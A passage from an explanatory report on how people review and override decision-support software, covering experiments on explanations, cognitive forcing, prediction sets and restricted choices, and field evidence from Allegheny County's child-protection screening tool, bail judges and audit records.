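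We can test the first explanation by replacing K with M. If it still sounds right, it can't help the manager choose between them. Each of the other three could lead the manager to reconsider K, and the last one also shows where to look for private information.

Information that lets managers check a recommendation helps only if they use it. Lane and colleagues found that evaluators relied on written reasons instead of verifying independently, even though they could read the submissions themselves. People who do examine a recommendation may trust their own reasoning too much, as the Tapestry allocators showed. A company could ask managers who overrule the software to name the fact it lacked or had wrong, which would also make the override easier to review.

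*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) recommends the stricter remedy of showing evaluators the recommendation without reasons during the early screening of ideas. It also suggests having the AI make the strongest possible case for each idea before people score it, to counter their tendency to focus on what could go wrong. The loan study is a reason not to hide everything. A company could leave out the persuasive paragraph but still show the main factors and the list of inputs, so evaluators have a chance to notice a contradiction.

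The right choice also depends on which mistakes do more harm. Okoone reports the researchers' view that written reasons may be useful in fraud detection or compliance, where an organisation may prefer people to be cautious. A missed fraud can cost far more than an unnecessary check, while a company looking for new ideas may lose more by rejecting a good one than by accepting a bad one.

A company can test its explanations on past cases, including some in which it knows the software was wrong. It would show the recommendations with explanations to some managers and without them to others, then compare how often each group follows right and wrong recommendations. If the explanations increase agreement with both, they are making the software more persuasive without helping managers tell when to disagree.

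## Experiments that show several options or evidence instead of one answer

An explanation still leaves the manager with one answer to accept or reject. Other experiments delay the answer, or replace it with evidence about each option or with a short list of options. Most of these experiments use paid online participants, whom researchers can recruit in large numbers and test on questions with known answers.

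### Making people think before they see the answer

In medicine, a cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick judgement at the moment of decision, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice. Its 199 participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

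One forcing design made people answer first and then let them revise. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, and a third showed it only if they clicked a button. For comparison, some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and others worked without AI.

| Picking the ingredient to remove | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
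| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing designs reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48% but hardly changed overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so these averages imply that when it was right, people who immediately saw its suggestion got about 72% of answers right, while people with a forcing design got about 67%. People with a forcing design rejected more bad advice, but probably more good advice too. They still did much worse on questions the AI got wrong than people who never saw its suggestion.

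People also rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). Their average ratings for trust and preference were slightly lower, but those differences could be due to chance. However, participants who gave higher trust and preference ratings tended to do worse on the questions the AI got wrong. A company that chooses an interface by user satisfaction could therefore end up with one that makes errors harder to catch.

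The benefit was also uneven. Among people who enjoy demanding thought, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers when the AI was wrong from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Deciding first might have helped the pilots who saw an early recommendation, but this experiment doesn't show whether it works better than simply waiting, because the three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from each other.

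### Paying people to think for themselves

Thinking takes effort, and a person who avoids it may be acting sensibly. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, put this into a formula. A person gains γ from a correct decision, loses β from a wrong one, and spends effort worth λ to work out an answer alone. If the AI is right with probability P_AI and the person with probability P_H, accepting the AI's answer pays at least as well whenever

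P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

Suppose a manager gains 10 points for a correct decision, loses 10 for a wrong one, and spends effort worth 3 points when working alone. A manager who would be right 90% of the time alone does better by accepting any recommendation that is more than 75% likely to be right. If the AI is right 80% of the time, accepting its recommendation is worth 6 points on average, while working alone is worth 5. The company may still prefer that the manager work alone, because it often loses far more from a bad decision than the manager does.

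A bonus for correct independent work can remove this incentive to defer. Under the formula, the bonus should be λ/P_H, or about 3.3 points here. Holstein and colleagues tested two kinds of bonus with 180 people who classified 30 distorted images. Without a bonus, people earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second group earned 3 pence for each correct answer, plus 3 if they had chosen to work it out themselves. A third group earned 3 pence, plus 6 for independent correct answers on images where the AI's confidence was low.

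The targeted bonus reduced over-reliance and improved the joint results, while the flat bonus led people to pursue the reward in ways that worsened performance. The rules paid for an independent answer even if it matched the AI's. Under the same rule, a manager could earn a flat bonus for independence by declining a recommendation and then entering it by hand. Targeting directs effort to cases where the AI reports low confidence, so it would have done little for the pilots in Texas, whose software treated an uncertain storm forecast as certain.

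### Evidence for and against each option

In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", which Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, describe as presenting competing hypotheses with the evidence for and against each. It makes no recommendation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with the usual approach, "recommend and defend". For the pump housings, the screen might look like this, with neither firm ticked.

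| Supplier | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| K | Scores 90 on price | Scores 70 on reliability, and all its late deliveries fell in winter |
| M | Scores 88 on reliability | Scores 70 on price |

This design makes the manager compare two firms. But someone still chooses which firms and which facts to show, so it can hide a good supplier just as a ranking can.

*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) argues that decisions vary too much in complexity for one kind of support to suit them all, and that researchers need to compare designs directly. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, did so with 290 people, who judged whether a set of sixteen words contained a particular theme. The AI was right 70% of the time. Some people saw its recommendation, with or without an explanation. Others saw no recommendation but could explore the evidence and the AI's uncertainty. Another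 group saw a recommendation and could also explore other interpretations.

All the groups were about equally accurate, including people who worked alone. People who saw evidence and no recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation, so showing only a recommendation would be better if accuracy and speed were all that mattered.

Benk and Miller also measured how much evidence people needed before they said a theme was present. This threshold, called the criterion, is

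c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(FA)],

where H is now the share of real themes that people accept, FA is the share of false ones they accept, and Φ⁻¹ is the same conversion as in the formula for d′. A higher c means more caution. Compared with working alone, a recommendation lowered c by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which could be chance.

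The most useful result for a designer may be that letting people explore alternatives beside a recommendation didn't cancel the recommendation's effect. They still lowered their threshold by 0.21.

A lower threshold isn't always worse. If a person with a sensitivity (d′) of 1 lowered their threshold from the study's baseline of 1.16 to 0.82, they would accept about 9% of false themes instead of 5%, but also 37% of real ones instead of 25%. That could be a bad trade in a forensic lab, where each false match is an accusation, but a good one when screening invoices for fraud. The 0.10 gap between the recommendation and evidence-only groups is also small, given that each estimate has a standard error of 0.06.

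People seem to want evidence when it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed an AI's verdicts on factual claims, with two source documents a click away in the same window. Participants named these documents as the most useful information whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed flawed. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues describe, people opened links to outside sources only 22% to 28% of the time, so where a company puts the evidence may matter a great deal.

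The participants always saw a verdict, so this wasn't a pure test of evaluative AI. The pilot sessions came closer to one. In those sessions, the researchers asked whether each claim was true and set no time limit, and people often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question to whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research, and allowed five minutes per claim.

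### Asking several AIs

Yin and colleagues imagine several evaluative models that draw on different sources and debate the hypotheses. A manager can already do something simpler by putting the same question to several AI systems. If three systems are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five systems, this rises to 83.7%.

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) found much smaller gains. Participants, recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, predicted a person's income bracket, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their partner again. They answered first, then read advice from one, three or five AI models and gave a final answer. Each model was right 70% of the time.

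Having three advisers instead of one raised average accuracy from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task and median accuracy from 64% to 68% on the dating task. It made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and having five advisers was no better than having one on any task. The advisers were models trained on the same data, so their mistakes were probably not independent.

Agreement among the advisers had a large effect on how readily people followed them, while the number of advisers had little. The table covers people who began with the right answer and then saw at least two of three advisers give the wrong one.

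| Kept their own right answer | Advisers split two to one | Advisers unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 60% | 21% |
| Reoffending | 75% | 42% |
| Dating | 65% | 32% |

All of these people had committed to an answer before they saw any advice, so deciding first gives only limited protection against a unanimous panel. Following the panel was often sensible, because the models were more accurate when they agreed. But systems that share data or a vendor can make the same mistake, so three matching answers from them may provide little more evidence than one.

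When one of five advisers dissented, people were less likely to switch to the majority's answer. On the reoffending task, the switching rate fell from 67% to 38%. A three-to-two split did not improve accuracy, and it lowered people's confidence on two of the three tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest highlighting minority views to prompt people to reflect, and arranging the reasons so that people can compare them.

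### A short list with a known error rate

A prediction set is a short list that contains the right answer at a rate the designer chooses. Designers usually build one with conformal prediction, which works with any software that scores each possible answer. Suppose a repair manager has to work out why a returned pump failed, and the software gives a probability to each of five causes.

The designer first takes nine past returns that the software wasn't trained on and whose causes engineers have established. Each return gets a score of 1 minus the probability the software gave to the true cause, so a high score means the software did badly. From lowest to highest, the scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.90.

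Next, the designer chooses α, the share of cases in which the list may miss the right answer. With n calibration cases, the threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. With nine cases and an α of 0.2, (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.75. For a new pump, the software scores every cause the same way and lists those that score no higher than 0.75.

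| Possible cause | Probability | Score | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn seal | 45% | 0.55 | Yes |
| Bad bearing | 30% | 0.70 | Yes |
| Wiring fault | 15% | 0.85 | No |
| Motor fault | 7% | 0.93 | No |
| Cracked housing | 3% | 0.97 | No |

If the software had given the seal a 90% probability, the list would contain only the seal. The list gets longer when the software is less certain, so the manager can see uncertainty that wouldn't be visible in a single recommendation.

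The guarantee comes from ranking the score of the new pump's true cause together with the nine old scores. If the ten cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new score is equally likely to hold any of the ten ranks. It therefore has an eight in ten chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the true cause is on the list. Independent cases from one unchanging source are exchangeable. If the company switches to a cheaper seal in March, returns from before March may no longer be exchangeable with later ones.

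The 80% is also an average. With nine calibration cases, the true rate for a given threshold has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, which falls below 4 with 120 cases. The rate can differ between kinds of case. For example, the lists could include the true cause for 86% of common pumps and 26% of a rare model that makes up a tenth of returns, and still reach 80% overall.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that it isn't clear how a person should best use such a list. The repair manager learns that the seal and the bearing are both plausible, but the list alone doesn't show that the seal is more likely. A prediction set also differs from San Francisco's near-optimal schedules because it contains at most one right answer, while officials could reasonably have adopted any of several schedules.

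### When people may not leave the list

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) found that people were less accurate when they could choose an answer that wasn't on the list they were given, even though allowing this is the obvious way to respect a manager's judgement. In the experiment, 2,751 participants gave 194,407 answers, sorting distorted photos into 16 categories such as dog, clock and truck. In the strict version, they had to choose from a list produced by a classifier. In the lenient version, they could also click "Other" and pick any category. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time.

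The strict version did better at every competitive setting of α. People using the lenient version missed a correct answer that was on the list more often than they found one that wasn't.

This seriously challenges the idea that people should always be free to override. The arithmetic is similar to the earlier example of managers A and B. Suppose the list misses the right answer in 50 of 1,000 cases, and people who can choose an answer outside the list find the right one in 20 of those 50. If that freedom also leads them to give up the right answer in more than 20 of the other 950 cases, or about 2%, they would do better without it.

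*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment in which people played a game about containing wildfires. An AI scored each burning tile that a player could act on, and the system blocked all but those that scored close to the best one. A setting ε, from 0 to 1, controlled how close a score had to be. At 1 the player could choose any tile, and near 0 the AI in effect made the choice. The researchers built an algorithm to search for the ε at which people did best.

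In an experiment with 1,600 participants, people who used the system to choose among the AI's top options did about 30% better than people playing alone and over 2% better than the AI alone. Because the human comparison group played without the system, the result supports narrowing people's options more directly than it supports forbidding them to choose outside the list.

The case for a strict list weakens in several situations that managers often face. If conditions change, a list built to miss 5% of right answers might miss 30%, and a strict rule makes every miss a certain error. The right option may also be missing from the candidates. If a pump failed because of a counterfeit part and the software covers only five other causes, no value of α will put the counterfeit part on the list. Similarly, software that chooses from twelve suppliers cannot recommend any of the twenty-eight that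 a filter removed.

Private information also matters. In the photo experiment, people and the classifier worked from the same image, and people had no outside information. The result is therefore strongest for decisions where the person knows nothing that the software doesn't. Car-parts merchants added the most value on new products, where they knew more than the software.

Many managerial decisions also lack the known answers required for calibration. Engineers can confirm that a seal is worn by taking the pump apart, but a company can't check its choice of supplier that way, so it can't honestly promise a supplier list with an 80% success rate.

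Even when a strict list raises average accuracy, it makes some people choose wrongly who would have been right alone. Average accuracy may be a poor guide for a doctor who knows the right diagnosis but can't enter it because the list omits it. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) presents a way to cap how often this kind of harm happens, and reports a trade-off between reducing it and raising accuracy.

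Restricting people's options can also change how they feel about the work. In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) had 274 people rescue simulated delivery drones from ten critical situations. Everyone saw six actions, but the AI allowed some people to select only one, two or four of them. People with one permitted action were the most accurate, because that action was always right, but they felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful than people with a choice. These effects grew over the ten situations. Permitting two actions avoided most of this loss of autonomy and meaning.

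Faas and colleagues also cite a case study of loan officers whose job had become entering data into an AI system and passing on its decisions. Some began to manipulate the data to get the decisions they wanted. After losing the ability to override the system directly, these officers still did so through its inputs, where an audit trail is less likely to record their disagreement as disagreement.

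One compromise is to have the person list plausible answers first and the AI refine the list. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) starts from this design. If the person's list contains the right answer, the AI must keep it with high probability, and if the list misses it, the AI should add it. This protects a correct answer that the AI ranks low, but only if the answer is among the categories the software knows. Over several rounds, the AI's lists change what the person proposes next, so a threshold calibrated in advance no longer holds.

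A company could also let managers go outside a strict list if they name the fact the software lacked, the same condition as for other overrides. In the photo experiment, going outside the list took almost no effort, so the results don't show how people would use that option if they had to give a reason.

### From online participants to managers

These effects are more likely to carry over to managers in direction than in size. Buçinca and colleagues paid people $2.50 for about fifteen minutes of work on meals they would not eat. A manager has more knowledge, more at stake and months to learn where the software fails. The manager may also have a boss who dislikes overrides, which no online participant had to consider.

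Knowledge of the task may help less than one would hope. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their threshold for saying yes was no different. These were laypeople who were good at word puzzles, so the experiment doesn't show how purchasing managers or judges would behave.

Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (*Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, 2026) observed and interviewed six intensive-care teams and had 25 physicians think aloud about treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They tried eight kinds of information, including unusual features of the case, what other doctors had done and a recommended plan. Some of it helped physicians resolve contradictions, and some led them to consider alternatives. Its usefulness depended on whether it fitted the decision at hand and added to what they already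 knew.

Experts often complain that decision support flags cases they have already noticed. According to Sivaraman and colleagues, no hospital had adopted the AI systems that recommend sepsis treatments. A novice may follow a bad recommendation because it is there, while an expert may stop looking at the screen. The qualitative study didn't measure whether any of the information improved treatment, but it suggests showing the extra information only in difficult cases.

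The decision times support the same conclusion. In the word puzzles, people took about 20 seconds longer per decision with evidence and no recommendation than with a recommendation alone. For the manager with two hundred approvals to clear before lunch, that would add more than an hour, and probably longer because a supplier's file takes more time to read than a puzzle's sixteen words.

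## Child protection and bail records: checking whether overrides were right

An organisation that wants to check its own managers' decisions does not have the known answers that those experiments had, so it has to rely on records of what the system showed, what the manager did and what happened next. Researchers have used such records to study real overrides in child protection and bail.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

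In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff take reports of suspected child abuse and neglect. State law requires an investigation of some reports, such as those alleging sexual abuse. For most others, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator, which the county calls screening in. Since August 2016, screeners have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Its first version estimated the chance that the child would go into care, or be the subject of another report, within two years. If any child's score for going into care reached 18, the tool labelled the report a mandatory screen-in, but staff could still decline to investigate if a supervisor approved.

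For a time, some of these scores were wrong because database queries returned zeros instead of facts about a family's history. The county later disclosed the fault, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used it to test whether screeners followed the wrong scores. For each report, the study had the score shown to the screener and a corrected score from rerunning the same model on the right data. It covers 11,802 reports on which screeners had a choice.

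If screeners had followed only the displayed score, two reports showing a 13 would have had the same chance of an investigation, whatever their corrected scores.

| Reports | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11–15, corrected score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, corrected score the same or lower | about 30% |
| All reports labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Reports labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |

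Screeners therefore overrode 43% of the mistaken mandatory labels, compared with 34% of all mandatory labels. They did much better with scores that were too low. Among reports that should have had the mandatory label, screeners investigated about the same share whatever the display showed, even when the displayed score for going into care was more than 12 points too low.

These screeners did respond to the tool, although people who ignored it entirely would produce a similar pattern. After the county introduced it, the share of reports investigated rose from 58% to 71% among those with a corrected score in the mandatory range, while the overall share stayed at about 45%.

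The investigators' findings also support the screeners. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11–15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the others. Investigators don't see the score, so it couldn't have influenced them directly.

This doesn't prove that screeners noticed the errors. Screeners may send an alarming call for investigation whatever the score, and families with a long history may also be the subject of more alarming calls. The corrected score is what the model should have displayed, which may still be wrong about the child. It may also include facts that emerged after the call, such as a different adult being responsible, though De-Arteaga and her co-authors think these changes affected the scores less than the zeros did.

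Screeners had heard the caller, and they could open the county's database and read the history that the tool had counted as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, an advantage that later recruits lack. The display gave no explanation and listed no inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues think a list of inputs might have shown screeners the zeros, but might also have led them not to open the original files.

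The test was possible only because the county had kept the displayed scores, since nobody can reproduce the fault afterwards. Suppose a screener saw an 8 and decided not to investigate, but the corrected score was 19. An auditor with only the family's data and the model would calculate the 19 and conclude that the screener had ignored a very high score.

### What later audits changed

Even a careful audit can go wrong if the records are poor. A team at Carnegie Mellon and other universities compared the decisions of Allegheny's staff with those the tool would have made alone. In April 2022, county employees told the researchers that their variable for identifying children contained errors, and suggested a better way to exclude families with open cases. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran the whole analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*.

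| | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 51,750 | 35,697 |
| Accuracy of the tool alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy of staff with the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |
| Gap between Black and white children's screen-in rates, tool alone | 20 points | 17.9 points |
| The same gap, staff with the tool | 9 points | 7.1 points |

The finding that staff reduced the tool's racial gap held up, but the finding on whether staff or the tool was more accurate reversed. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their data can settle which was more accurate. They also doubt the accuracy measure, because an investigation can affect whether a child goes into care, and because screeners aren't trying to predict the outcome the tool predicts.

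In late 2018 the county also adopted a second version of the tool, which Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) describe in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. This version no longer predicts further reports, partly because a high score could reflect a custody dispute in which relatives keep calling the hotline. It also uses the allegations themselves, which the first version did not, and drops data on public benefits. A score of 18 therefore means something different in each version.

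The county also replaced the mandatory label with a default. If a report scores above 17 and involves a child aged 16 or younger, the screen shows a high-risk notice instead of the number, and a supervisor who decides against an investigation must justify that decision in writing. About 24% of reports met these conditions.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, dealt with the tool's changing versions by using the third one to score reports from 2013 onwards. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in reports involving Black children than white children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points, although an Associated Press investigation had raised the concern that it might harden racial disparities. The share of reports that staff screened out and that were followed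 by a child going into care within six months fell from 1.50% to 1.17% for white children and from 3.02% to 2.70% for Black children. Two of the three researchers helped to build the tool, and the study compares different periods rather than randomly chosen groups.

Rittenhouse and colleagues also mention that, before the tool, the county expected screeners to review a family's data but couldn't tell whether they had. They add that screeners never learned what happened to the families, so they had little chance to improve.

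In another American county, Grimon and Mills (2026) ran a trial, reported in *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, that let teams of social workers consult a similar score for a random set of families. Hospital admissions for child injuries were 21% lower in that group. Hospital records cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families, so they avoid much of the problem with using entry into care as a measure.

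Grimon and Mills also analysed the notes that the teams typed as they talked. The score seemed to turn the discussion towards facts it left out, such as family structure and recent changes at home. The teams didn't investigate more of the children with high scores, so an auditor who only measured adherence would have missed the benefit.

### Judges who overrode a bail algorithm

The Allegheny fault gave researchers scores they knew were wrong. Usually an algorithm works as designed, and the question is whether people improve on it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied that question in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, in a large mid-Atlantic city where bail judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail.

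By law, these judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. An algorithm scores both risks from 1 to 6, using facts such as age and previous arrests. It recommends detaining defendants with the highest score for a new arrest, about 16% of cases, and releasing everyone else, sometimes with conditions. The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release, or 18% overall.

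When they overrode the algorithm, 10% of the judges did better than it would have and 90% did worse. Nearly 70% did worse than if they had chosen at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points.

The better and worse judges overrode about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, much like managers A and B in the earlier example. Their results seem to differ because they used private information differently. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

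Angelova and her co-authors could examine this because they could see most of what each judge had known. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, and the researchers had copies of those reports.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Bail overrides are hard to check mainly because defendants can commit misconduct before trial only if the judge releases them. When a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have come to court. Leaving these people out would bias the comparison, because the judge may have detained them for good reasons. If the researchers had made no assumptions about them, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

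Angelova and colleagues narrow this range in five steps. The numbers in the example are invented.

1. They compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. A judge who releases 95% of defendants may see more misconduct than one who releases 75% without being a worse predictor. If a judge releases 85%, the comparison is with an algorithm that releases the 85% with the lowest scores.
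2. They use the fact that judges work in rotating shifts. Among people arrested at the same time and place, it is close to chance which judge hears the case, so the judges face similar defendants.
3. They take the defendants whom the algorithm would release and look at how different judges treated them. Suppose one judge released 80% of this group, and 12% of those released committed misconduct. A second released 90%, with 13% misconduct, and a third released 95%, with 13.5%. A line through these points reaches 14% misconduct at a release rate of 100%. The algorithm would release the whole group, so 14% is the estimate of its misconduct rate.
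4. They repeat this for other score cutoffs, to get an estimate for the algorithm at each judge's release rate.
5. They subtract the algorithm's estimated rate from the judge's actual rate. A judge who releases 85% of defendants and sees 16% misconduct has done two points worse than the algorithm. They then adjust the overall results for chance, since some judges had few cases.

The third step depends on extending the line to a release rate that few judges reach. The extension is short for the low-risk groups, because some judges released nearly everyone in them. The researchers also extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst possible outcomes beyond that, and at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

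Estimates about the detained defendants are much less certain. The line for all defendants implies that 14.7% would commit misconduct if the court released everyone, while the actual rate among the 83% whom judges released was 15.9%. At face value, only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, which would mean judges were detaining the safer people. But raising the estimate for all defendants by one percentage point, to 15.7%, is well within the margin of error and would raise the rate among detained defendants to about 15%.

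The method also assumes that judges have only one legitimate aim. A judge who releases a mother so that she can look after her children may expect her to miss a court date and decide the risk is worth taking. The law in this city doesn't allow that reasoning, but most managers are expected to balance several aims. Measuring their decisions by a single outcome would make some good ones look like mistakes.

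Lenders, employers and purchasing departments have the same difficulty with the people and firms they reject. They can reduce it by assigning similar cases to managers at random and recording which manager got each case. They could also follow the software in a small random share of cases, as the car-parts retailer did, or look for an outcome they can observe whatever the manager decides, like the hospital admissions.

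### What a useful record contains

These studies suggest which records an organisation should keep, regardless of what the law requires it to log. The table shows an invented entry recording the manager's rejection of firm K for the pump-housing order.

| Field | Sample entry | What an auditor couldn't find out without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Manager 12, assigned by rota | Whether some managers got harder cases |
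| Options shown, in order | K (already ticked), M, R. Nine others ranked but not shown, 28 removed for short delivery history | Whether a better supplier was on the screen, and whether managers just take the first |
| Scores and model version | K 82, M 77.2, R 73.8. Version 2.3, price 60%, reliability 40% | Whether the manager saw a faulty score |
| Information available | Three summaries and price quotes. Manager also opened K's delivery file | Whether the manager overlooked a fact or never had it |
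| View before the advice | M, fairly sure | Whether the recommendation changed the manager's mind |
| Final choice | M | Whether the manager overrode the software |
| Reason | K's late deliveries all fell in winter, and the plant needs these parts in January | What the manager knew that the software lacked |
| Time taken | 6 minutes | Whether the manager had time to read the file |
| Outcome | By 31 March, M had delivered 11 of 12 loads on time. K's result unknown | Whether the choice worked out |

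The software should save the scores as they appeared on the screen, because recalculating them later could hide a fault like Allegheny's. Each supplier also needs one permanent identifier so that an auditor doesn't count the same firm twice. The software should record unknown outcomes as unknown rather than as zero. In the bail data, counting every detained defendant as a case without misconduct would have made detention look like a perfect decision.

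The manager's view before seeing the advice is the record organisations are least likely to keep, because collecting it takes an extra step. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) explains why it matters by separating the decision a person would make without a recommendation from whether the person complies with one. The final choice alone doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose 90 of a manager's 100 final choices match the software. If 85 of them already matched beforehand, the software may have changed only five decisions. If 40 matched, it changed at least fifty, and an auditor should check whether those changes were improvements.

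Asking for a person's view first every time would be slow, but doing so for a random sample of decisions may be enough. At one in twenty, a manager with two hundred approvals would be asked ten times. The sampled decisions may not be typical, because answering first can change how people use advice, as the cognitive forcing experiment found.

People may choose first and think of a reason afterwards, so an auditor should check the stated reason against the files, in this case K's delivery dates. Free-text answers take longer to analyse than menu choices, but they can include reasons that nobody anticipated. An experienced manager may recognise a familiar problem in seconds, so a short decision time doesn't prove carelessness. But someone who clears two hundred different approvals in twenty minutes has spent an average of six seconds on each and can't have read the files.

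### When the record becomes surveillance

A record this detailed would also let an employer watch every decision its staff make. Staff who expect to be questioned about each override, but not about agreeing with the algorithm, have a good reason to agree. They may also record reasons that protect them instead of their real ones, which would make the record less useful.

Some evidence suggests that scrutiny has this effect. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that bail judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges' behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. An election puts much more pressure on people than an internal log does, but both make them think about how a decision will look later.

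Recommendations may also protect people from blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. This is consistent with the idea that a recommendation reduces the consequences of a mistake for the judge. Scrutiny therefore doesn't always make people harsher, and it may push them towards whatever the software recommends.

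However, De-Arteaga and her co-authors cite research in which holding people accountable reduced automation bias. The effect may depend on what people have to answer for. Having to explain how they checked a recommendation gives people a reason to check it, whether or not they follow it. If they only have to explain overrides that are followed by bad outcomes, they have a reason to avoid overriding.

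A court that ranked judges by their visible mistakes would reward detention, because misconduct shows up only among released defendants. Ranking individual judges is also statistically unreliable. Judges in the bail study heard an average of about 610 cases each and released about 507 defendants. With a misconduct rate near 16%, chance alone could move a judge's rate by about 3.2 percentage points in either direction, which is more than the average difference of 2.4 points between judges and the algorithm. Angelova and her co-authors report results for the judges as a group because most of their estimates for individual judges are too imprecise. A purchasing manager with forty orders a year would be even harder to assess.

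An organisation can reduce the risk of surveillance by deciding in advance who may use the record and for what. Auditors could see a code instead of each manager's name, and line managers could see results only for groups. The organisation could rule out targets for the override rate and delete decision times once an audit is finished. It should also ask for reasons for a random sample of agreements, not only for overrides. Staff should be able to read and correct their own entries and learn how their decisions turned out, which Allegheny's screeners could not.

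The drawback of these limits is that an organisation that never looks at individuals may miss a manager who approves everything unread or consistently treats one group of people worse. It could let auditors identify a manager when there is a specific concern, provided a second person approves and the manager has a chance to respond. In child protection, the record also contains sensitive facts about families who never agreed to be in it, so the organisation has to protect those families as well as its staff.

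## Three tools that made disagreement costly or removed an option

An audit trail may show that staff almost never override a system, but not why. They may agree with its recommendations, or they may have found that disagreeing causes them too much trouble. An American health insurer and the immigration authorities in Britain and the United States have used software that formally left the decision to a person. At the insurer, managers reportedly set staff a target for staying close to the software's forecast. In Britain, officials reportedly had to explain why they rejected a recommendation but not why they accepted one. The American immigration agency removed its software's ability to recommend release.

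### A target for days in a nursing home

More than 31 million Americans get Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, through private plans called Medicare Advantage. When a member leaves hospital for a nursing home, the plan pays only while the member needs daily skilled care there. The company naviHealth manages these stays for several insurers, including UnitedHealth, which bought it in 2020.

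Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated naviHealth for the health news site STAT in 2023, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints their articles. The company's software, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of 6 million earlier patients. It produces a six-page report that includes an expected length of stay and a target discharge date.

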